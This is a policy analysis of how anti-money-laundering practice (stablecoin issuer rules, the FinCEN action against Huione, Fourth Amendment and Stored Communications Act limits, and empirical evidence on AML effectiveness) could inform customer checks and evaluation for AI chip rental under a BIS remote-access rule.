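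Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* says that customer checks under the proposal would generally cover only the "primary market", meaning people who deal directly with the issuer. They would not cover someone who gets the coin from a friend or an exchange. But issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

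In June, FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed customer identification requirements with the same limit. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies considered making issuers check every holder but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible. That seems right, because an issuer that had to identify every later holder would have to stop people from paying each other freely, which is what the coins are for.

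None of these customer rules appears to be final. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency finished its own stablecoin rule on October 21, 2026. That rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption but leaves anti-money-laundering duties to a separate rule. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the FinCEN rules as proposals on November 5.

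A chip maker, like a stablecoin issuer, knows its direct customers but not necessarily later owners. The issuer can also freeze coins that reach the wrong person, but the chip maker has no established power to freeze a chip. In computing, only the data center can do anything similar.

### Estimates of criminal money

Blockchains record every payment publicly, which should make crime easier to measure, but someone still has to decide which addresses belong to criminals. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, a consultancy's copy of a 2025 FATF statement, puts fraud and scams on blockchains at about $51 billion in 2024. Investigators can also watch stolen coins move without being able to recover them. The statement reports that North Korea stole $1.46 billion from the exchange ByBit in 2025 and that only 3.8 percent, or about $55 million, had been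 recovered.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell blockchain tracing and benefit if crime looks both widespread and traceable. One of them, Chainalysis, found that a marketplace run by the Cambodian conglomerate Huione had processed at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021. That figure is a total for all payments through the marketplace, not an estimate of criminal money.

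FinCEN's own estimate for the whole Huione group was at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. FinCEN doesn't sell a tracing product, but it used commercial tracing software for part of its analysis and was arguing for action against the company. It attributed about $37 million to North Korean thefts and $300 million to online scams, together less than a tenth of the total, so outsiders have little basis for checking the rest.

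### The action against Huione

Huione combined several businesses that a launderer might need. Huione Pay had branches in Cambodia and exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Huione Crypto ran an exchange. Haowang Guarantee ran a marketplace on Telegram, where merchants sold laundering services and, according to the tracing company Elliptic, electric batons and shackles for imprisoning workers in scam compounds.

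Existing rules had done little to stop Huione. Cambodia's central bank had banned payment firms from dealing in cryptocurrency since 2018. Three Huione companies had registered with FinCEN as money services businesses, two of them apparently using the address of a mail-forwarding service in Denver. In July 2024 Huione admitted that its customer checks were "seriously insufficient".

That month a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a Huione wallet. Two months later Huione launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as "unfreezable". Freezing therefore works against criminals whose issuer cooperates, but it gives them a reason to find or create one that will not.

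Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury declare a foreign financial firm a "primary money laundering concern" and bar American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for it. FinCEN proposed using this power against Huione in May 2025 and dates the final rule October 14. Banks must also take reasonable steps to keep Huione from using a foreign bank's correspondent account, and must warn any foreign bank they have reason to believe serves Huione.

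Huione Pay replied that it was independent of the group and had hired consultants to improve its controls. It offered no evidence of independence, and FinCEN rejected the claim. Meanwhile, Telegram banned Haowang's marketplace, and Haowang sent its customers to another one in which it had bought a stake. The tracing company Global Ledger counted more than $10 billion in transactions involving Huione wallets between May 1 and June 17, 2025.

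Huione Pay then reappeared under another name. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026), a company called H-Pay got a Cambodian license in June 2025 and by November had put its signs on Huione Pay's headquarters and several branches. A journalist who contacted a Huione Pay hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. In December, after a run on H-Pay, a notice on its door offered depositors a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's license in April 2026.

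In June 2026 FinCEN proposed adding H-Pay to the rule, along with any "successor entity" that acquires Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. To estimate banks' future costs, FinCEN assumed a 50 percent chance each year that it would have to notify them of another successor.

The run on H-Pay suggests that the pressure hurt Huione, although the loss of Huione Pay's Cambodian license may have mattered as much as the American rule. Cutting off a foreign service takes continued work. A data center operator blacklisted by BIS could likewise transfer its servers to a new company with the same managers. A definition like FinCEN's would cover the new company at once, but sellers and lenders would still need BIS to tell them its name.

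### A travel rule for rented chips

Seven years after FATF adopted its standard, only 36 countries report taking any supervisory action over the travel rule. BIS's 90-day deadline for existing data centers may be long enough to end service to a known Chinese customer, but much too short to build a system that carries ownership information through a chain of resellers.

Such a system would need a common form that every data center accepts, as correspondent banks do with the Wolfsberg questionnaire. When the Japanese reseller in the earlier example sublets 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company, it could send the Malaysian data center the company's legal name, headquarters, ultimate parent and owners, along with the number of chips and the rental dates.

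This should be easier than Maple's task. The data center already knows which reseller it is dealing with, so it does not have to work out who controls an anonymous address. Large rentals are also few and last for months, which leaves time to question the reseller's answers before the customer gets access. The sunrise problem would remain, because a reseller in a country without the rule could refuse to name its customers. The data center could refuse to serve that reseller, but it would lose business if its competitors did not also refuse.

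Privately owned chips resemble private wallets because their owners can use them without going through a provider. FATF warns that criminals can run openly available AI models on their own chips to escape the safeguards of commercial AI services. Chips are easier to control than wallets before they are sold, since nobody can create a thousand of them for free, but harder to monitor afterward because no public record shows what they compute.

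A thief with a private wallet usually has to return to an exchange to get ordinary money, which gives investigators another chance to identify him. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips can also run the model on them, and may never need a compute provider.

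## Constitutional limits on compulsory customer records

When a thief sells stolen cryptocurrency on an exchange, the exchange's records connect his name to the theft. Banks and compute providers also hold records that customers might not want the government to see. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", determines whether American investigators need a warrant to get these records.

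To get a warrant, investigators must convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which orders someone to hand over documents, is much easier to get. A prosecutor or agency can often issue one without a judge, and the documents need only be relevant to an inquiry. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether investigators intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did, the intrusion was a search, which normally requires a warrant. Company records are a hard case because the customer has already shared the information with the company.

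### The first challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act

In June 1972 a bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the Treasury from enforcing the Bank Secrecy Act. Under the Act, banks had to keep copies of most customer checks above $100 and report cash transactions above $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both duties by six votes to three in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974).

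The court held that a bank that copies a check does not seize the customer's papers for the government, because the bank is a party to the transaction. Many banks had already copied checks for their own purposes, and the copies stayed at the bank until the government used ordinary legal process, such as a subpoena. The court gave little weight to the cost of copying, which for Bank of America was $392,000 in 1971, about 0.2 percent of its net income.

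Reporting was harder to justify, since the information went straight to the government. The court ruled that the $10,000 reports did not violate the banks' rights, because the reports covered "abnormally large transactions in currency", the banks already had much of the information, and companies have a weaker claim to privacy than people do. The court did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights. None of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000, so they had no standing to sue over the reports.

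Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned in a concurrence by Powell that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the act already went too far, because an agent who read someone's checks could learn who his doctors and political allies were and what religion he practiced. He compared the act to a law that would make telephone companies record every call for the government. Justice Marshall objected that, under the majority's reasoning, a customer who sued when the bank made the copy was too early, but one who waited until the government asked for it would be too late.

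### Mitch Miller's bank records

Marshall's prediction came true two years later, in a case that began in January 1973, when firemen at a burning Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Federal agents took grand jury subpoenas to his two banks, which gave them copies of his checks and other records without telling him. Prosecutors used the checks at his trial. An appeals court overturned his conviction because a prosecutor's office, not a court, had issued the subpoenas.

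In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It held that any defect in the subpoenas was irrelevant because Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, which belonged to the banks. Even the original checks were commercial documents that he had voluntarily shown to bank employees, and a customer who does this takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on.

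This reasoning became known as the third-party doctrine. A person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection for information he voluntarily gives to someone else, even if he expects the other person to keep it confidential. In 1979 the court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials.

Justice Brennan dissented in *Miller*, quoting at length from a California decision that had reached the opposite result under nearly identical words in the state's constitution. The California judges reasoned that sharing information with a bank is not really voluntary, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account. This is the most serious objection to *Miller*, and it has grown stronger as people have given companies more of their private information.

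The *Miller* majority also noted that the government had used narrowly directed subpoenas, and said it was not ruling on wide-ranging inquiries into intimate matters at officials' discretion. *Miller* therefore supports routine reporting less than its broad language suggests.

### What Congress changed in 1978

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Under the Act, a federal agency that wants a person's bank records must generally use a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. The agency must first tell the customer what it wants and why, unless it has a warrant or a court allows a delay. After receiving notice, the customer has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by mail, to ask a court to block the request.

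The act has large gaps. It protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it does not cover the furniture importer, which is a company. It does not restrict state police. It also exempts grand jury subpoenas from most of its requirements, so it would hardly have helped Miller.

The act also lets banks keep filing any report that a federal law or regulation requires. Banks therefore send currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports to FinCEN without notifying the customer, who doesn't get the chance to object that the act provides when an agent asks for records.

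### Location records and the limits of the doctrine

The Supreme Court first set a major limit on the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, under a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. By five votes to four, the court held that the FBI had needed a warrant. It reasoned that the records showed the suspect's movements in detail, and that he had not shared them voluntarily in any meaningful sense, because a phone produces them automatically and people can hardly do without one. The court said it was leaving *Miller* in place.

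The court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google look for phones that had been near the building. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* recounts that the appeals court had split seven to seven on whether this was a search. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it was.

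UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case involved only a few hours of location data, while earlier cases involved days or months. Five justices joined the reasoning that people can reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location records, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

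*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that customers lose all protection for their data once a company holds it. But its holding concerns location data, and courts still apply the third-party doctrine to other sensitive records. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches. If courts don't protect search histories, customers will struggle to win protection for a computing provider's invoices.

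### Financial records since *Carpenter*

James Harper, a bitcoin investor, tried to use *Carpenter* to protect his account records at the exchange Coinbase. The IRS had obtained records on about 14,000 Coinbase customers with a "John Doe" summons, which covers everyone who fits a description instead of a named suspect. Harper argued that this violated his privacy, and that the IRS should have told him about the summons and let him respond.

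In September 2024 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. Baker McKenzie's *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (2024) explains that the judges regarded the summons as fact-finding that did not decide Harper's rights or liabilities. Harper then asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the third-party doctrine for digital records. The court declined in June 2025, a year before *Chatrie*. The ABA Banking Journal reports that it gave no reason. The refusal left *Miller* in force for financial accounts, though declining to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below.

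Challenges to FinCEN's border order, which requires money services businesses near Mexico to report cash transactions well below the usual threshold, have been more successful. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment and the law on how agencies make rules. In October, a second Texas judge adopted the same reasoning, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Both rulings protect only the businesses that sued.

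On July 13, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that covers money services businesses in the Southern District of California. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* says the court objected that FinCEN had imposed broad reporting duties without asking for public comment beforehand. The judges declined to decide the Fourth Amendment claim, according to a passage quoted by the privacy blog Papers, Please! (2026). The appeals court that covers Texas heard arguments in November 2025 but had not ruled by early September 2026, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents the challengers.

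The Texas case could test Powell's warning. The original border order applied to transactions starting at $200, equivalent to less than $28 in 1972, when the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold. Few people would call such a transaction abnormally large. But the plaintiffs are businesses, so even if they win on the Fourth Amendment, the ruling might not settle what their customers could claim.

FinCEN has also lost on its statutory authority. A Texas judge struck down its rule on reporting certain home sales, ruling that the law FinCEN relied on let it require procedures but not those reports (Best Law Firms, *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule*). A Florida court reportedly upheld the same rule. For now, opponents of financial reporting have a better chance of showing that an agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step than of overturning *Miller*. BIS's authority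 for parts of its remote-access rule is also in doubt, so opponents of that rule would probably start with the same arguments.

### A company's right to refuse an inspector

A company has Fourth Amendment rights of its own. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records. The Court indicated that an administrative subpoena would be enough, since a hotel could contest it before complying.

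The Supreme Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, where inspectors may not need a warrant. Renting out computers is probably not one of them. An American cloud company could therefore insist on a chance to contest BIS's demand for its customer files. BIS might avoid this by making access a condition of an export license. A foreign company that runs a data center in Malaysia could rarely rely on *Patel*, because the Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners' property abroad.

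### Keeping, showing and reporting records

*California Bankers* would strongly support a duty to keep records of who rented chips, how many, and how they paid, because the provider is a party to the rental. The same reasoning probably covers usage logs that the provider already produces to run its machines. It does not extend easily to a customer's code, training data or models, which the provider stores for the customer, much as a bank holds a safe-deposit box. Making the provider copy them for investigators would resemble Douglas's example of recording every telephone call.

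Under *Miller*, most customers' constitutional objections would fail if the government asked for their names and invoices. The law is less certain for workload data. Total chip-hours reveal little about anyone, but detailed logs might show what a program does or where a researcher logs in each day. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* would give an individual researcher a reasonable argument that the government needs a warrant, but would help a company with thousands of chips much less. Investigators would probably need a warrant for stored content, since a federal appeals court required one for emails in 2010 even though an internet company held them.

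A duty to report without being asked is the most vulnerable of these demands to constitutional challenge. A report that a customer has rented more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP would resemble the reports of large cash transactions in *California Bankers*, and the duty to file it would probably survive. A duty to describe every small customer's project would come much closer to the inquiry Powell warned about. A duty to report the contents of customers' files would be very hard to defend.

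### The Stored Communications Act

Even a report that the Constitution allows could be illegal under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what cloud providers can volunteer to the government. The act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, and it also sets out what investigators need in order to demand records:

| Records | What investigators generally need | Examples |
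|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | A subpoena | Name, address, payment method, dates of service |
| Other usage records | A court order based on specific facts | Detailed logs of chip use and network traffic |
| Stored content | A warrant, in practice | Code, training data, models |

BIS can therefore ask an American provider about a named customer. But the act has no general exception for reports required by regulation, whereas the Right to Financial Privacy Act has one for banks.

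The Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies report certain foreign customers, relying on emergency economic powers that Congress granted in 1977. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in its 2024 comments that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids such disclosures. When two laws conflict, the later, more specific one usually prevails, and the 1986 act is both. The department never finished its rule, so no court has decided the question.

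The government could reply that a company negotiating individual contracts with three large tenants may not be serving "the public", and that a landlord supplying only a building and power does no processing. Providers could also report totals without names, or write consent to reporting into their contracts, since the act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. But if a regulation forced every provider to demand that consent, customers could say they had never really given it. These replies might work for particular data centers, but they are a weak basis for a duty on the largest cloud companies.

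The remote-access rule mostly avoids the conflict, because a data center gives its information to a chip seller instead of the government. BIS can then ask the seller for its file. Requiring American cloud companies to report customers directly to BIS, even for a short list of clearly defined events, would be much safer if Congress first added an exception to the act. Congress could limit the exception to the customer's identity, its owners and the amount of computing it rents, and keep the warrant requirement for everything the customer stores.

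## Whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime

The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act without requiring the government to show that the act reduced crime. Researchers have since looked for that evidence, and they disagree partly because they define success differently. The rules could take money from criminals, help convict them, deter them, or make laundering more expensive, and one of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a bank's report might help convict a drug dealer who has already spent everything he earned, and a fraudster who gives up because no bank will take his money never appears in any statistics.

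| Possible effect | What could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering criminal money | Sums confiscated as a share of criminal proceeds | Nobody knows the total proceeds |
| Convicting people | Convictions that would have failed without banks' reports | Agencies seldom record what a report contributed |
| Deterring crime | Crime where rules tightened, compared with similar places where they did not | Governments usually apply new rules everywhere at once |
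| Making laundering dearer | The fees that professional launderers charge | Fees usually come to light only when police catch the launderer |

### Pol's calculation

Critics often cite a calculation by Ronald Pol, a researcher from New Zealand. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), he concluded that the rules have less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the annual worldwide figures he used. Criminals generate about $3 trillion, and the authorities recover about $3 billion of it. Businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. The two main ratios are:

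$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1 percent of proceeds recovered

$300 billion ÷ $3 billion = $100 of compliance costs for each dollar recovered

Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. The weakest number is the $3 trillion. It is close to an updated version of a 2011 estimate from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which put criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world output in 2009. The same share of 2018 world output, which was about $86 trillion, is $3.1 trillion.

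UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put criminal money at 2.3 to 5.5 percent of world output by combining others' earlier estimates, which had been made by different methods. UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) notes that the laundered part, 2.7 percent, falls within the International Monetary Fund's range of 2 to 5 percent. This is weak support for the estimate, because the Fund's range comes from a 1998 speech by its managing director, who gave no calculation for it.

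Pol's recovery figure also looks too low now. The Financial Action Task Force reports that the United States alone recovered more than $18 billion between 2021 and 2025, or about $3.6 billion a year. The table therefore shows the calculation for recoveries of both $3 billion and $10 billion, using 2018 output throughout.

| UNODC estimate | Criminal proceeds | Share recovered, if $3 billion | Share recovered, if $10 billion |
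|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.3%) | $2.0 trillion | 0.15% | 0.51% |
| Central (3.6%) | $3.1 trillion | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| High (5.5%) | $4.7 trillion | 0.06% | 0.21% |

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2 percent of the proceeds of drug trafficking and other transnational organized crime, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, surveyed member countries for 2010 to 2014 and found a confiscation rate of 1.1 percent, eleven times Pol's figure. Each year, authorities froze or seized about €2.4 billion and finally confiscated €1.2 billion, out of estimated proceeds of €110 billion. Much of the difference from Pol's figure comes from Europol's estimate of proceeds, which covers a limited group of illicit markets and equals only 0.9 percent of the EU's output. With UNODC's 3.6 percent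 instead, the confiscation rate would be under 0.3 percent. In a 2023 assessment, Europol reported that seizures had risen to an average of €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021, still less than 2 percent of estimated proceeds.

The ratio of costs to money recovered does not depend on estimates of total criminal proceeds, but the cost estimates are no more certain. If costs are $206 billion worldwide, as LexisNexis estimates, and $10 billion is recovered, each dollar recovered costs about $21. At the high end, Back in Beirut (2023) quotes David Lewis, a former executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, as mentioning cost estimates of up to $1.3 trillion. If only $3 billion is recovered, that would be more than $400 per dollar. Under any plausible figures, the costs exceed the money recovered.

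### What the recovery rate leaves out

Pol's stronger claim, that the rules barely affect criminal finances, does not follow from his arithmetic. If the rules persuaded half the world's fraudsters to stop, the authorities would have less fraud money to recover, and the recovery rate might not change. The rate also excludes convictions in which the authorities recover no money. But it can also overstate the rules' effect, because police would have found some of the recovered money without help from banks.

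One can ask instead how much crime the rules would have to prevent to justify their cost. On Pol's figures, with each dollar of criminal proceeds counted as a dollar of harm, the answer is:

$300 billion ÷ ($3,000 billion + $300 billion) ≈ 9 percent

The harm per dollar varies widely, so this is only a rough guide. Nobody has shown whether the rules prevent 9 percent of profitable crime.

Defenders of the system made a similar argument at a conference in January 2025. *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (Sharman, 2025) recounts that the Financial Action Task Force's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, called the system a work in progress and said that the new round of country evaluations would put much more weight on effectiveness. Another objection was that no one can condemn the system without knowing what the world would be like if it didn't exist. That is right, but it applies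 equally to claims that the system works. Lewis, who is more candid than most defenders, says comparisons like Pol's have many problems but help to show that the system needs better measures.

In *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018), the criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday had explained why such measures are missing. There is no credible measure of how much money criminals launder, so no one can tell whether the amount rises or falls. Governments also recorded no baseline before they introduced the rules. Official evaluations instead count activity, such as reports filed, prosecutions and seizures. Pol quotes the three researchers' complaint that these exercises bear little resemblance to what social scientists mean by evaluation, "namely how well an intervention does in achieving its goals".

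If a country's laundering prosecutions double, the cause may be better detective work or more laundering. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force's own finding that strong compliance does not necessarily reduce illegal activity.

### Convictions without visible deterrence

*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the most thorough recent review, finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but does find evidence that the system helps the authorities prosecute criminal enterprises. Reuter describes the results as "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" in Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*.

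The finding about prosecutions fits the FBI and IRS figures, which show that many investigations involve banks' reports but not how much the reports contribute. Comparing countries is one way to learn more. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) examine how the number of suspicious transaction reports relates to later laundering convictions in the European Union. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a government that takes laundering seriously will probably both collect more reports and hire more prosecutors. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) give a related warning about the link between strict rules and low crime, since wealthy countries can better afford complex rules.

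Nazzari and Reuter blame much of the failure on poor execution. The countries that pushed for the system left out important parts of it, large banks repeatedly broke the rules, and regulators supervised them badly. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives an example of such an omission, the American failure to cover lawyers and real estate professionals. Pol calls blaming banks a "convenient fiction" and suspects that the design itself is at fault. If Pol is right, similar rules for computing providers would disappoint even if they were carried out well. The existing evidence cannot settle the dispute, because no country has run the full system well for long enough to allow a comparison.

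Even well-run rules might deter some criminals very little. Sharman, summarizing Nazzari and Reuter, notes that many drug dealers receive cash and spend it on new stock and everyday expenses, so they may never need a bank. Haak's *To Launder or Not to Launder* (2025) includes this in a mathematical model of crime by giving dirty money some value to a criminal who never launders it.

In an invented example, a drug dealer values a dirty dollar at 80 cents, because he can buy groceries with it but not a house. If a launderer charges 9 cents, the dealer ends up with 91 cents of clean money. If stricter rules push the fee above 20 cents, he stops laundering and keeps the dirty dollar. The rules therefore cannot reduce the value of his crime by more than about 12 percent, from 91 cents to 80, however strict they become. A corrupt minister who wants an apartment in London might value a dirty dollar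 at only 30 cents, so the rules could take away two-thirds of what he gains. They should therefore deter grand corruption more than street dealing, if banks apply them to ministers.

The 9 cents is a realistic fee. *Name Your Price*, a preprint on professional launderers in 90 large American cases between 2007 and 2024, found a median commission of 9 percent. But the sample includes only cases the authorities discovered, and the median does not show whether stricter rules raised the fee.

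A high laundering fee would not by itself prove that the rules reduce crime either. Joras Ferwerda, an economist who studies the laundering market, finds that launderers are specialized and hard for criminals to locate, which gives them local monopolies. Launderers could therefore charge a lot even if the rules were weak. He also finds that criminals' demand responds little to price, because they eventually need laundering to spend their money. A higher fee would then mostly move profit from criminals to launderers.

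### Better evidence from Colombia and American counties

Comparing places that a rule affected to different degrees gives better evidence than worldwide totals. Colombia tightened its rules in 2008 to keep drug money out of banks. In *Drug money and bank lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found that deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking.

This is good evidence that the rules changed where people kept their money, although some of those who withdrew it may have been innocent customers who disliked the new questions. The study does not show that drug trafficking fell. It does show that banks that had relied on deposits from the trafficking areas cut lending in other municipalities. Slutzky's working-paper version reports that small firms borrowing from those banks lost sales, invested less and reduced employment. In an earlier version, Slutzky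 and colleagues used satellite data on night lights to check whether the lost business had moved to other firms or into the informal economy, and concluded that it had not.

*The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties that the White House drug office designates as high-intensity drug trafficking areas with other counties, before and after American enforcement rose in late 2012, around the time of HSBC's settlement. The rules were the same everywhere, but compliance should have cost more in the trafficking counties, especially for small banks.

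Small banks retreated from those counties, and large ones took their place. The number of branches and total lending to small firms did not change noticeably compared with other counties. Small businesses grew and house prices rose, which Ağca and colleagues attribute to the way large banks lend. Crime rates did not change noticeably in FBI data from 2010 to 2016.

The result on crime comes closest to a direct test of whether tougher enforcement reduces it, but it doesn't settle the question. The FBI's figures mostly count offenses that victims or others report to the police, such as robbery and burglary, so they would not show a fall in drug sales or laundering. Tougher enforcement could also have reduced crime equally in both groups of counties, which a comparison between them would not detect. Crime was also a side question for Ağca and colleagues, who mainly wanted to rule it out as the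 reason local economies improved.

They also looked for signs that criminals had moved dirty money elsewhere. If it had gone from bank accounts into businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as bars and restaurants, those businesses should have grown in the trafficking counties, but they shrank. The evidence on housing is less clear. Some of the money could have gone into housing, because title companies did not yet have to identify the owners behind all-cash purchases. But prices rose most in poorer neighborhoods, whereas launderers who want to store a lot of money usually prefer expensive property.

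Evidence from the Caribbean suggests that criminals do move their money to other channels when rules tighten. Maskus, Peri and Rubinchik modeled a drug cartel that can put its money into offshore investments or ordinary businesses, and predicted that stricter rules on one would send more money through the other. They then found that business activity in American counties responded to changes in anti-money-laundering rules in Caribbean jurisdictions. The Financial Action Task Force had already written in 2006 that criminals "tend to migrate to other methods" (quoted in Colella, Maskus and Peri 2024). The two American findings are compatible, since a cartel that loses an offshore account might buy a restaurant even if a local dealer who loses a bank account does not.

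### What to record from the first day of a compute rule

BIS can still revise the remote-access rule, so it has a chance to collect the evidence that bank regulators never did.

BIS would first need to state an aim that someone could check. Bank anti-money-laundering policy shows the risk of leaving the aim unclear. When Ferwerda (2018) asked European officials and prosecutors about the goal of their policy, the answers included fighting drug crime, confiscating assets and complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations. In a large survey that Sharman describes, compliance specialists asked governments to explain more precisely what the rules are for.

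BIS might want to reduce the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, or to slow the progress of their best models. It could judge the first by counting rented chips, but to judge the second it would need to estimate how much computing Chinese developers use in total, including chips they smuggle in, buy from Chinese manufacturers or rent in the United States, where the rule does not appear to apply. If rentals in Malaysia fell by half and those other sources grew by the same amount, the rule would achieve only the first aim.

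The rule is already in force, so BIS has missed its chance to measure the market beforehand. But data centers keep billing records, and BIS could ask license applicants to provide those for the twelve months to October 2026 and to list the headquarters and known owners of each large customer. These records would miss hidden owners, so BIS should also investigate a random sample of customers from scratch to estimate how many were missed. Repeating the investigation each year would show whether concealment was growing.

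With a baseline, BIS could also see how customers respond to the threshold. Sharman describes a study in which Ferwerda and others searched a Danish bank's transactions for suspicious clusters just below likely reporting limits, and found none. BIS could look for restricted customers that rent slightly fewer than 758 H100s. If there were five such customers before the rule and forty after it, customers would clearly be adjusting to the threshold. Staying below it is legal, so BIS could use the cluster only to decide where to look for customers that are secretly connected.

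For every investigation, BIS should record what first raised suspicion, whether information from customer checks helped, and how the case ended. The IRS publishes figures on what first raised suspicion but not on whether information from customer checks helped, so outsiders cannot tell how often banks' filings were useful. BIS should also record the hours that data centers spend on checks and the lawful customers they refuse, so that it can weigh the burdens of the checks against their benefits.

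BIS is unlikely to suspend its license requirement for an experiment, but it could introduce further duties in stages, such as a duty to verify the owners of a data center's largest customers. It could, for example, pick 30 of 60 data centers at random to begin six months before the rest. Random selection, which made the shell-company experiment informative, would make the two groups similar at the start apart from chance differences.

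Even this design can mislead if customers move. In an invented example, each group of data centers starts with 100,000 chips rented to companies with restricted owners. Six months later the early group has 60,000 and the late group has 90,000, so the new duty seems to have removed 30,000. But the same numbers would appear if demand fell by 25,000 in both groups for unrelated reasons and customers with 15,000 chips moved from the early group to the late one:

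100,000 − 25,000 − 15,000 = 60,000

100,000 − 25,000 + 15,000 = 90,000

In that case the duty would not have reduced the total. BIS could check for this by asking providers in the late group where their new customers had rented before. It could also start the duty for all providers in a region at once, which would make it harder for customers to move. But there would then be fewer groups to compare, so chance would affect the result more.

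Someone outside BIS should check the results. Italy's central bank and intelligence unit share confidential data with researchers, which is one reason so much of the good research on bank reporting is Italian. BIS could give GAO or university researchers similar access, with customers' names removed.

BIS should also set a deadline for the review that is harder to ignore than the one the Treasury missed for reviewing its cash-reporting thresholds. If the new checks on owners expired after three years unless BIS published an evaluation, the agency would have a reason to keep the records.

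## How computing providers differ from banks

Bank supervisors must find rare crimes among millions of ordinary payments, and they depend on firms that range from global banks to corner shops that cash checks. A supervisor of compute providers would watch far fewer firms and customers, but would find it harder to define wrongdoing.

### Fewer firms to supervise

FinCEN receives Bank Secrecy Act reports from about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers. By contrast, a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

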